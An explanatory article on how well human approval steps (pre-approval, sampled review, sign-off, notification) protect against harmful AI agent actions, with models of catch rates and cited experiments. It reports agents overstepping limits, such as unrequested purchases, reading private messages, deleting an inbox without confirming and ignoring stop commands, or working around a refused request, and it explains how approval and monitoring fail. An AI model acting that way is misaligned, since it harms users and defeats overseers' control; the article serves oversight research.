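# How much protection different kinds of human approval of AI agent actions provide

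## What kinds of human approval are there, and what is each supposed to prevent?

Human approval of AI agent actions is a safeguard in which a person permits, checks or takes note of what an AI agent does. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the commands the model proposes, so its output can change something in the world. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats an agent as the combination of the model, the surrounding software (the "harness"), the environment where the actions take effect, and the user or institution that delegates the work. Approval steps are part of the harness, so the same model may only make recommendations in one product, take reversible steps with approval in another, and act directly in a third.

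An agent action is one operation that the agent performs through a tool, such as running a command, sending an email or making a payment. Suppose a small company has an agent that answers email, organizes shared files and pays suppliers. Nearly all of its actions are harmless, but it could also email the salary spreadsheet to an outside address, delete a folder that has no backup, or pay a forged invoice. The cause may be a misread instruction or prompt injection, which is text that an outsider plants in an email or document so that the model follows it as an instruction. The company's office manager is the approver, and how much the manager can do about these harmful actions depends on the kind of approval the company has set up.

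### The four kinds

The kinds of human approval differ in whether the action waits for a person's approval, what share of the actions the person sees, and whether the effect can still be undone by the time the person looks.

In blocking pre-approval, an action runs only if a person approves it first. The agent may prepare a payment, for example, but no money moves unless a manager approves it. In sampled review, a person examines only a chosen share of actions, usually after they have run. A manager might, for example, open one in every twenty emails the agent has sent. In post-hoc sign-off, a person attests to the work after the agent has finished it, as when a manager signs the month's payment report. In notification-only approval, a person receives notice of an action, which goes ahead unless they intervene.

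| Kind | Does the action wait? | What does the person see? | Is undoing still possible? | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking pre-approval | Yes | Each action that the rules send for approval | Nothing has happened yet | Prevents the harm |
| Sampled review | Usually not | A chosen share | Sometimes | Finds harm for repair and stops repeats |
| Post-hoc sign-off | No | The finished result, seldom each step | Sometimes, but later | Finds harm for repair, or only records who accepted the work |
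| Notification-only | No, or only for a short time | A notice of each action | Yes during a cancellation window, less surely afterwards | Limits the harm, or prevents it if the person is quick |

Most of these kinds of approval are older than language models. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale of ten levels of automation, reprinted in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), includes a computer that acts if the human approves, one that allows a limited time for a veto, and one that acts and then informs the human. The scale has no level at which the human reviews a sample of actions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) includes sampling in a newer scheme for software security, in which a person sets limits in advance, can halt the machine while it works, and audits a sample afterwards. Real deployments often combine kinds of approval in this way, and each part then needs its own assessment.

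The fourth column of the table depends on the action at least as much as on the kind of approval. Nobody can recall an email once the recipient has read it. A bank may recover a payment if the company reports it quickly, and a deleted folder can be restored if a backup exists. By the time the manager signs off the month's payments, a forged invoice among them may be three weeks old and the money gone. The signature then serves only as a record, for an auditor, of who accepted the work. Sampled review can also miss a one-off harm entirely, such as a leaked spreadsheet outside the sample. It works better when the harm repeats, because if the agent pays the same false supplier every Friday, a reviewer who finds one payment can stop the rest.

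This is why proposals for agent permissions tend to save blocking for actions that are hard to reverse. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) would let agents do low-risk reading with only a log, but would require fresh approval from the owner for external messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and deployments. All three of the company's bad days involved actions on that list. Under the same proposal, a single consent screen before the work begins would not be enough, because it gives nobody a way to stop a call mid-task.

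### Cases that fall between

The kind of approval a person is giving depends on what they see and what happens if they do nothing. Product labels are a poor guide to which kind it is.

Merging code is the most common mixed case. A coding agent usually delivers its work as a pull request, a proposal to add a finished change to a project's main version. The reviewer sees the change after the agent has edited the files and perhaps run dozens of commands, but the change is not released until someone merges it. The review can therefore keep a faulty payment routine from reaching customers, but it comes too late to protect a password the agent leaked while writing the routine. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* describes a smaller block within this one. By default, automated workflows, which may have access to secrets, do not run on the agent's changes until a person clicks to allow them. If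 a project requires approvals, approval from the person who gave Copilot the task does not count towards the required number.

An automatic reviewer is a separate AI model that approves or refuses an agent's action in place of a person. Since September 2026, a project can count Copilot's code review as one of its required approvals, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The setting is off by default, but when it is on, an approved pull request may not have been reviewed by a person.

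When users approve a plan, they approve a whole task in advance. In the plan mode of Claude Code, a coding agent, the agent researches and writes a proposal but ordinarily makes no edits until the user accepts it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user then chooses whether to approve each later edit or let the agent continue under an automatic reviewer. A plan is easier to judge than a string of commands, and people seem to engage with it more. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single permission requests. Some of those rejections may not be about harm, since a user may just want the task done differently. A plan also describes only what the agent intends to do, so a user who approves "Pay the outstanding invoices" can't tell from that plan whether one of the invoices is forged.

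The "always allow" button is another way for one approval to cover several actions. The person approves the first action, and later ones of the same type run without human approval. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that this kind of remembered choice was the most common option in the products they examined, and pointed out that every click expands what the agent may do without asking.

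A request that proceeds after a timeout is a notification, even if it is labeled an approval. Google's coding agent Jules presents a plan with a button to approve it, but if the user navigates away, the plan eventually goes through on a timer, according to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this kind of design more openly, proposing a middle tier for medium-risk actions in which the user gets a notice and perhaps 30 seconds to cancel. When Claude Code runs unattended in its manual mode, it instead denies any call that needs approval and has none. For the company's agent, this difference could decide whether a payment requested during the manager's lunch is sent.

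### Words for measuring an approver

Suppose the agent sends the manager 100 requests in a week, four of them harmful. The manager refuses one harmful request and three harmless ones. The base rate is the share of actions sent for approval that are harmful, here 4%. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that the approval step stops or finds, here one in four. The false-stop rate is the share of harmless actions that the approver refuses, here three in 96, or about 3%.

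The approval rate is the share of requests approved, harmful or not, and in this week it is 96%. It doesn't determine the catch rate. A second manager who refused four harmless requests and approved all four harmful ones would have the same approval rate but would have caught nothing. Companies can read approval rates from their logs, but to measure the catch rate, someone has to know which requests were harmful. One way to know is to run a seeded test, in which a tester places a known harmful request, set up to have no real effect, among ordinary ones and sees whether the approver stops it.

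Coverage is the share of harmful actions that reach the approver. If four more harmful actions ran that week without producing a prompt, coverage was one half, and even the most careful approver could not have stopped those four. Even under blocking pre-approval, it is quite normal for the approver to see few of the agent's actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, a boundary that restricts which files and networks the agent can reach, and only 720 (7.2%) would have interrupted a user in manual mode. That percentage does not measure coverage, because the harmful actions are, one hopes, concentrated among the 720, and the snapshot does not count harmful actions inside the sandbox.

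### What agent products use

Two surveys from 2026 show how common blocking pre-approval is. Wang and colleagues found that 15 of 21 production systems asked a person at run time as of April. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) studied how individual users set and enforce permissions, reviewing 21 proposed permission systems and trying out five commercial agents in May and June. Only three of the 21 proposals rely on the user to judge actions as they come up. Most of the rest are designed to spare the user that work by checking actions against rules in code or by using an AI model. By contrast, four of the five commercial agents (the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode and Codex) ask the user at least some of the time.

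The fifth, ChatGPT's agent mode, works through a remote browser, and the testers found no way to approve or deny its actions. It opened Gmail, which the ordinary chat mode needed permission to access. The Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even with drafting set to "Needs approval", and the testers reproduced this at least three times. An unapproved draft is a minor error, but an office manager who had chosen that setting would reasonably believe that no draft was created without their approval.

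Michael and Roesner's classification has no category for sampled review, sign-off or notification, which probably reflects its focus on permissions more than what people do. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four forms of oversight work: setting controls beforehand, planning together with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result. Sampled review is missing from this list too. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at one large technology company, so the interviews show that these four forms of oversight exist but are weak evidence of how common they are.

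The surveys also describe the market just before it changed. Wang and colleagues wrote in the spring that no deployed system trusted a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making an automatic reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same default for most Claude apps on those plans. The user now sees mainly the actions the reviewer has blocked, but the old prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. OpenAI's documentation for Codex still lists the user as the default reviewer and an automatic reviewer as an option. Where an automatic reviewer handles the prompts, human review tends to move to the end of the job. Adobe, a customer Anthropic features, runs its agent this way and has engineers review and sign off on the finished pull requests.

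### Counterparts in medicine and industry, and one reversal

Hospitals and factories have used all four kinds for decades. A pharmacist who checks a prescription before handing over the drug gives blocking pre-approval, and so does a supervisor who issues a permit before a crew opens a pipe. A factory inspector who tests a few items from each batch is doing sampled review. A senior doctor who countersigns a trainee's notes is giving sign-off. A control-room alarm resembles notification because it alerts the operator to a change, but the plant usually keeps running unless the operator acts.

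Much of the measured evidence, though, comes from clinical decision support, software that checks a doctor's order against the patient's record and warns of problems such as an allergy. A soft stop is a warning the doctor can dismiss with a click or by giving a reason, while a hard stop requires the doctor to change the order or get outside help. The override rate is the share of warnings that people dismiss to carry on. Alert fatigue means that people respond less to warnings as the warnings become more numerous, repetitive or irrelevant.

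Overriding a medical alert reverses the roles in agent approval, though in both cases a busy person clicks and the action goes ahead. The doctor has proposed the order and the machine objects to it, so an override dismisses a warning. With an agent, the machine proposes the action and the person is supposed to notice any problem and object, usually without a warning. Wang and colleagues found that most approval prompts in products show a bare command on a single line, and some only ask whether to allow the action. A few explain the risk, including the prompts Google's Gemini CLI uses to ask for wider permissions.

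The reversal matters for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. This bias would make a doctor more likely to heed the alert, but it makes the office manager more likely to approve the payment. A high override rate can therefore reflect distrust of the machine, while a high approval rate can reflect trust in it, and neither rate can be converted into the other. The two cases are more alike when an automatic reviewer blocks an action and a person decides whether to let it through, because that person has seen a warning and clicking to proceed overrides it, as in the medical case.

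## How can the protection from an approval step be calculated?

An approval step stops a harmful action only if five things happen. The action has to reach the approver, who has to attend to it, recognize that it is harmful and refuse it, and the refusal has to take effect before the harm does. The protection, meaning the share of all harmful actions that the step stops, is the product of five probabilities:

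protection = coverage × attention × recognition × refusal × effect

Each probability applies only to the actions that got through the previous stage. Recognition, for instance, is the share of harmful requests that the approver identifies as harmful, counting only those they have read.

Suppose that at the small company whose agent answers email and pays suppliers, 80% of the agent's harmful actions produce a prompt. The office manager properly reads 70% of those prompts, recognizes the harm in 60% of the ones they read, and refuses 90% of what they recognize, and 95% of the refusals hold. Each of these invented figures is at least 60%, but their product, the share of harmful actions the approval step stops, is only 29%. Protection can't exceed the smallest factor, and improving that factor helps most. Perfect recognition would raise the company's protection to 48%, whereas a manager who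 always refused what they recognized would raise it only to 32%.

Experiments on approval usually measure only the middle factors of this product. They show every harmful request to every participant and count each refusal as a success, so the catch rate they report is attention × recognition × refusal. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers approved or denied an agent's requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. With the best of four screen designs, volunteers refused 76% of the violations. That screen relies on a monitor that traces where each file came from, and a violation the monitor misses never reaches the person. In a separate test, the monitor detected 89% of violations. If both figures held in one system, its protection could not exceed about 68% (0.89 × 0.76).

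### Where the product breaks

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, counted what happened at several of these stages. People without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group of 35 first set standing rules (allow, ask or never) for four types of action. Of the group's 245 overreach actions, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 run without review. The other 199 went to the participants, who approved 133 and refused 66. Excluding the 31 blocked actions, coverage was 93% and the catch rate was 33%, which multiply to 31%. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

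Coverage can be much worse when users turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging files and lists user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the files (some reports involved both). The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can show where the approval process failed but not how often it fails.

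A refusal can also fail to take effect. After one software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, the agent continued in a different way, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. Yan recounts an incident in which a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming and did not stop when she told it to.

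### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) describe much the same requirements without numbers. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, they argue that human oversight is effective if and only if the overseer has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

- Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the outcome, which corresponds to effect. A stop button that doesn't work gives none, and neither does an override that is available for a split second.
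- Epistemic access means knowing enough about the risk and how to avert it. It takes in recognition and much of coverage.
- Self-control includes being able to keep one's attention on the job. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, work that may be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk, and it bears mostly on refusal. A person who has to file a report after every override may let through an output they know to be wrong.

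All four conditions are necessary, so oversight fails if any one is completely absent, just as a zero anywhere makes the product zero. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a list that matches the five factors more closely: the relevant information must be available, the overseer must detect it, interpret it correctly, and be able and willing to act, and an intervention must be feasible. Both frameworks work as checklists for a design. Multiplying the factors also shows that a design can do tolerably on every item and still stop fewer than a third of harmful actions, as the company's did.

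### The product for each kind of approval

The factors stand for different events in each kind of approval.

| Kind | Protection is the product of these shares | Factor likely to be weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking pre-approval | harmful actions that trigger a prompt × prompts the person reads × harm they recognize × requests they then refuse × refusals that hold | Recognition, or coverage once users turn prompts off |
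| Sampled review | harmful actions in the sample × items the person examines with care × harm they recognize × cases they report × cases still open to repair | Coverage |
| Post-hoc sign-off | harmful actions that leave a trace in the finished work × traces the person examines × harm they recognize × signatures they withhold × cases still open to repair | Effect |
| Notification-only | harmful actions that trigger a notice × notices the person reads in time × harm they recognize × actions they try to cancel × cancellations that work | Attention |

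Blocking does best on the last factor, the share of detected harmful actions whose harm is prevented, which should be close to 100% if the software enforces the refusal. With sampled review and sign-off, the money or data may already be gone by the time the person finds a harmful action, so leaving out this factor can greatly overstate the protection. Sampling also limits coverage, since a manager who opens one email in twenty at random will see only about one in twenty of the harmful ones. With notification, a manager who is in a meeting during the 30 seconds allowed for cancelling gives no protection, however good their judgment.

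### Telling harmful requests from harmless ones

Recognition and refusal are hard to separate by watching an approver. A manager who approves a forged invoice may have noticed nothing, or may have found it a little odd and let it go. Signal detection theory deals with this by also counting how often people make the opposite mistake, such as rejecting a genuine invoice.

The theory assumes that every request gives the approver some amount of evidence of harm. Harmful requests give more on average, but the two groups overlap, because a genuine invoice can look odd and a forged one can look ordinary. The approver refuses any request whose evidence exceeds a certain level, the threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average harmful request and the average harmless one:

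d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-stop rate)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. An approver who catches 84% of harmful requests and wrongly refuses 16% of harmless ones has a d′ of about 2. An approver who refuses harmful and harmless requests equally often has a d′ of 0. An approver with a d′ of 1 could catch 16% of harmful requests while wrongly refusing 2% of harmless ones, or catch 84% while wrongly refusing 50%, depending only on their threshold for refusing.

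In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers with a plain approval prompt caught 45% of violations and refused 8% of legitimate requests, which gives a d′ of 1.26. With the best screen, they caught 76% and refused 14%, a d′ of 1.77. Signal detection theory predicts that they would have caught about 65% if they had still refused only 8% of legitimate requests. So roughly 20 of the 31 extra percentage points came from telling the requests apart better, and the rest from being readier to refuse. In Yan's study, people who approved each action individually blocked 60% of overreach and let through 94% of required actions, for a d′ of about 1.8. Harmful requests made up half of the requests in one experiment and seven in 18 in the other, far more than they would at work.

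The formula assumes that evidence varies as much among harmful requests as among harmless ones, which may be false. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* reports that screeners' d′ fell when experimenters merely told them to flag bags more readily, but a measure that allows for unequal variation did not change significantly. If evidence in approval prompts varies unequally in the same way, the best screen in Hossain's study improved discrimination by more than the figures above suggest.

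Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using signal detection theory to study how people find an AI system's errors. They argue that features of the task, the system and the person can change sensitivity or response bias (the readiness to report an error on given evidence). This leads to testable predictions. If a stern reminder to be careful affects only response bias, it should raise both the catch rate and the false-stop rate. Showing the manager that a supplier's bank details changed yesterday provides better evidence, so it should raise the catch rate without causing more false stops. Measuring accuracy alone would not distinguish these cases. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes this point about AI decision aids, which can leave two users equally accurate but with different evidence thresholds.

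Fatigue could lower people's sensitivity to danger or raise their threshold for stopping an action. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain that if sensitivity declines during a long watch, people catch less and raise more false alarms, whereas if the threshold rises, both rates fall. In an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the share who stopped a planted dangerous command fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers stopped safe commands, so they may have become worse at spotting danger or more inclined to approve.

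Langer and colleagues also apply the theory to unfair outputs, where someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anything counts as an error. Someone must likewise choose what counts as overreach by an agent. Yan counts an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight as overreach, but 30 of the 34 people who judged every action approved it. Those 30 may well have understood the request and been glad of the help. Without that action, the catch rate for all 34 would be 68% instead of 60%.

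### Where the threshold should be

The best threshold depends on how common harm is and on what each kind of mistake costs. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, give the expected value of a threshold as a sum over the four possible outcomes (right and wrong refusals, right and wrong approvals), each weighted by its probability and payoff. The threshold that maximizes this sum tells the approver to refuse when

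likelihood ratio > (harmless requests ÷ harmful requests) × (cost of a wrong refusal ÷ loss that a right refusal avoids)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the request is harmful than if it is harmless. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, refusing a harmless request wastes $5 worth of someone's time, and the approver has a d′ of 1.8.

| Loss from one harmful action | Likelihood ratio needed to refuse | Catch rate | False-stop rate |
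|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 10 | 35% | 1.5% |
| $5,000 | 1 | 82% | 18% |
| $50,000 | 0.1 | 99% | 65% |

A tenfold fall in the base rate has the same effect as a tenfold fall in the loss. If harmful requests fell to one in 10,000, an approver guarding against $5,000 losses should catch only 35% of them, even with the same skill and care. In the last row, the approver refuses nearly two thirds of the harmless work. Few companies would accept that. At such stakes, it makes more sense to give the approver better evidence or prevent the agent from taking the action.

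People don't follow this rule closely. Lynn and colleagues note that they do not easily adapt their thresholds to payoffs. When targets are rare, security screeners usually become less ready to report one, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, although *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* also describes shifts in the opposite direction. The threshold that suits the manager is also probably higher than the one that suits the company, because a wrong refusal takes the manager's time straight away, while most of the loss from a forged invoice falls on the company.

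Maximizing accuracy would be the wrong goal for an approver because some errors do much more harm than others. In the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), people who take advice from an AI that is more accurate than they are do better by leaning towards acceptance. That is right if all errors are equally bad, but an approver who leans that way is treating a $50,000 loss as no worse than a few wasted minutes.

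### Why the approval rate reveals so little

A 97% approval rate is as compatible with excellent review as with reflexive clicking. Anthropic takes that rate for Claude Code's permission prompts as a sign that many users click through by reflex. Suppose ten of 10,000 requests are harmful. An approver who refuses 300 at random catches 0.3 harmful requests on average, and catches none about three times in four. Another approver refuses 300 that include all ten. Both approve 97% of requests, and their false-stop rates are nearly identical, at 3.0% and 2.9%, but the first has a catch rate of 3% and the second has one of 100%.

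The share of requests an approver refuses equals base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false-stop rate. When one request in 1,000 is harmful, going from catching nothing to catching everything lowers the approval rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. Almost all the rest of the approval rate depends on how the approver treats harmless requests. A flawless approver would refuse ten requests in 10,000 and approve 99.9%, so a company that pressed its managers to refuse more could easily end up with more false stops and no more protection. The approval rate limits the catch rate only when the approver refuses fewer requests than there are harmful ones. Anthropic's experiment, in which testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, is better evidence of careless clicking than its approval rate.

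### When a second approval helps

If two approvers each miss half of the harmful actions and their misses are independent, together they miss a quarter. Independence means that the second approver is equally likely to miss a harmful action whether or not the first missed it. In general, the joint miss rate is the first approver's miss rate times the second's miss rate on the harmful actions that the first missed.

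That second number is usually worse than average, because some harmful actions are harder for everyone to spot. Suppose half of the harmful actions are obvious, so that each approver misses 10% of them, and half are well hidden, so that each misses 90%. Each approver misses 50% overall, but 41% get past both, even if the two never speak to each other. Hossain's study found a mild version of this pattern, though the numbers are small. With the best screen, volunteers approved 22 of 80 violations that only earlier steps could reveal, compared with 7 of 40 that were evident from the request itself. With a plain log of events, they approved 29 of 80 and 10 of 40.

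In Anthropic's experiment, an automatic reviewer judged the same commands as the testers, which allows a direct check of whether their misses were independent. Of the 1,053 commands, the reviewer missed 116 and the testers missed 910. If the misses were independent, both would have missed about 100 commands, but both missed 110. The testers stopped 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only 5% (six of 116) of those it let through. Adding a human tester to the reviewer would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, compared with 90.5% under independence.

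The testers in that comparison were not relying on the automatic reviewer, but in a workplace each approver may take less care because the other exists. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they documented the roles and found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between the two designated overseers. A second layer also adds its own false stops if either layer can refuse.

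Some of the dependence is rational. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that a person working with an automatic classifier should use a lower threshold when the classifier has raised an alert than when it has not. If an automatic reviewer stops 89% of harmful actions, harm is about nine times rarer among the actions it passes. For the approver guarding against $5,000 losses, the optimal catch rate on those actions therefore falls from 82% to about 37%, so the two layers together stop 93% of harmful actions, not the 98% obtained by multiplying the original miss rates. By the same reasoning, a person whom the agent asks to overrule a block should need much less evidence of harm to refuse.

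## How often do people stop a harmful agent action when asked first?

Two experiments from August 2026 tested blocking pre-approval directly, with very different results. When Anthropic planted a dangerous command among the permission prompts of a coding session, 13.6% of testers refused it. When Yan asked people to approve or refuse each step of a simulated assistant's day, they refused 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. Both figures are catch rates for harmful actions that reached a person. They don't account for coverage, the share of harmful actions that reach a person at all, which users of real agents reduce a good deal.

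### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior was being measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

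Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Allowing for chance in which testers were recruited, the underlying rate plausibly lies between 11.6% and 15.8% (the 95% confidence interval). Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%, interval 87% to 91%), including 800 that testers had approved. With samples this large, chance in recruiting testers can't explain the difference. But the interval doesn't account for chance in which commands were chosen, and Anthropic does not report how many different commands the vendor used. If it used only a handful, the experiment tested few kinds of harm.

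Fatigue probably explains most of the fall from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through them faster from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the dangerous command's position at random. The later commands seem to have been no harder to recognize, since the automatic reviewer's rate stayed flat regardless of session length.

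Because each tester saw only one command, it is also unclear how much care varies between people. One tester in seven may read every prompt and stop nearly any harmful command, or every tester may read one prompt in seven. Choosing approvers well could help a company a lot in the first case but not at all in the second.

Anthropic published the experiment in the article announcing that the automatic reviewer would become the default, so it was arguing for its own product. That matters more for the reviewer's 89% than for the testers' 13.6%. The test suited the reviewer, because the company built it to block the sort of command it would call clearly dangerous. A tester's click on "approve" is hard to misinterpret. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had reported that the reviewer missed 17% of 52 overstepping actions from real sessions, and called switching to it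 "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully. The August experiment doesn't contradict this, because it measured ordinary approvers, few of whom seem to have been careful.

The test environment is a bigger problem for the human figure. Testers with disposable files lose nothing by approving a deletion, and may well know that. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 82% of software practitioners said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. People guarding their own code would probably stop more than 13.6% of harmful actions, though nobody has measured how much more. Being evaluated should have made the testers more careful, which would have raised the figure, but they refused so few actions that the effect can't have been large.

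### What users do with real prompts

In manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Users approved 97% of these prompts in Anthropic's August count, up from 93% in March, but neither figure measures how often they stopped a harmful action. Anthropic does not say whether both figures count the same kinds of prompt. If they do, the refusal rate fell by more than half in five months.

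Anthropic's figures on users' settings are more informative because they bear on coverage. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules are narrow. But 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive, since a Python script can also delete or send files. (Anthropic's wording leaves unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules.) The share was growing by about one percentage point a week. At some time, 62% of users had bypassed prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed.

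If harmful actions are equally common in all sessions, that last figure alone limits coverage to about 75%. At the testers' catch rate, protection would be about 10% (0.75 × 0.136), before any reduction for the allow rules. Equal frequency is a guess, since people may bypass prompts mainly inside sandboxes, where less can go wrong, or mainly on long unattended runs, where more can.

Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests. The higher rate may well reflect closer attention, but it doesn't show how often users recognize harmful plans, because they also reject plans for other reasons. If one plan in 100 were harmful and users rejected every such plan, 38 of every 39 rejections would still have some other cause, such as a library the user dislikes or a step that seems unnecessary. Rejecting a plan also wastes little effort, because the agent has not yet done the work.

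Anthropic also looked for harm that had got past real users. It took sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged in May and June 2026, from accounts that had opted in to data use, and had a model grade how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. An unrequested action at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may differ in other ways. The comparison also doesn't count the actions users refused, so it can't give a catch rate. It shows that actions this serious get past manual approval, or past the rules that suppress the prompts, in real use as well as in experiments.

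### What approvers say they do

Practitioners' own accounts are more favorable than the experiment's results. Of the 107 people who answered the permission questions in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim, and 21% said they approve by default. If nearly half of approvers really read carefully, then either careful readers often fail to recognize a clearly dangerous command, or Anthropic's testers were much less careful than the survey's respondents. Respondents probably overstated how careful they are, but 34% still said they had become less careful over time.

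People in the same survey seem to ration their attention. About 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than others, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. This sometimes works. When an agent running in a confined environment asked to delete the whole C drive, one interviewee wanted to know why before going any further. But the strategy depends on harmful requests looking different from routine ones. It also fails under time pressure. Another interviewee said that with three hours to deliver, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it.

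Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't reliably review its actions as closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code, so reviewing the code would not reveal the harm. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. The reason can't be determined from the survey, but possibly the heaviest users both hear about more incidents and face more approval prompts.

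### Approving an assistant's day, action by action

Yan studied a different group from any of these, 113 people who lived in the United States, worked outside the software industry, and received $10 for about 11 minutes. Each supervised an assistant through the same scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which were overreach. The assistant sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans. Each prompt described the action in plain language, with the amount, recipient or data involved, and put the technical name behind a "more info" icon. The actions did not affect anyone's real money or messages.

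Yan compared three permission designs. In the first, 34 participants approved or refused all 18 actions themselves. In the second, an AI model let eight of the required actions run and passed the other ten actions, including all seven overreach actions, to 44 participants. In the third, the design with standing rules, 35 participants saw a prompt only where their rule was "ask". The table gives the share of prompts that participants refused.

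| Action beyond the task | Every action approved individually | After automatic review | Where the user's own rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 4 of 34 (12%) | 7 of 44 (16%) | 0 of 31 (0%) |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 22 of 34 (65%) | 22 of 44 (50%) | 12 of 31 (39%) |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 22 of 34 (65%) | 28 of 44 (64%) | 12 of 29 (41%) |
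| Read recent bank transactions | 22 of 34 (65%) | 26 of 44 (59%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 27 of 34 (79%) | 31 of 44 (70%) | 16 of 31 (52%) |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 23 of 34 (68%) | 27 of 44 (61%) | 12 of 31 (39%) |
| Read private messages | 22 of 34 (65%) | 25 of 44 (57%) | 6 of 23 (26%) |
| All seven | 142 of 238 (60%) | 166 of 308 (54%) | 66 of 199 (33%) |

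The 238 decisions in the first column come from only 34 people judging the same seven actions, so they are not independent. The uncertainty around 59.6% is larger than the 95% interval of 53% to 66% that independent decisions would give.

Apart from the airport call, the refusal rates in that column range from 65% to 79%, and with 34 people per action, differences of that size could easily be chance. People refused the permanent deletion of a work record exactly as often as they refused $12 of insurance. They seem to have considered whether they had requested an action more than how bad it would be. If so, there is no reason to expect people to catch serious mistakes much more often than trivial ones, at least when both look like ordinary errands.

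The rule-writers did worst, blocking 39.6% of overreach through their "never" rules and refusals combined. After adjustment, this was 20 percentage points less than under individual approval (95% interval 8 to 32). It was also 14.5 points less than under automatic review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision to a prompt. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked both overreach actions of that type without obstructing any of the day's tasks, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. When prompted, participants also approved 24 of the 56 actions that they themselves had said, before the task, an assistant should never take.

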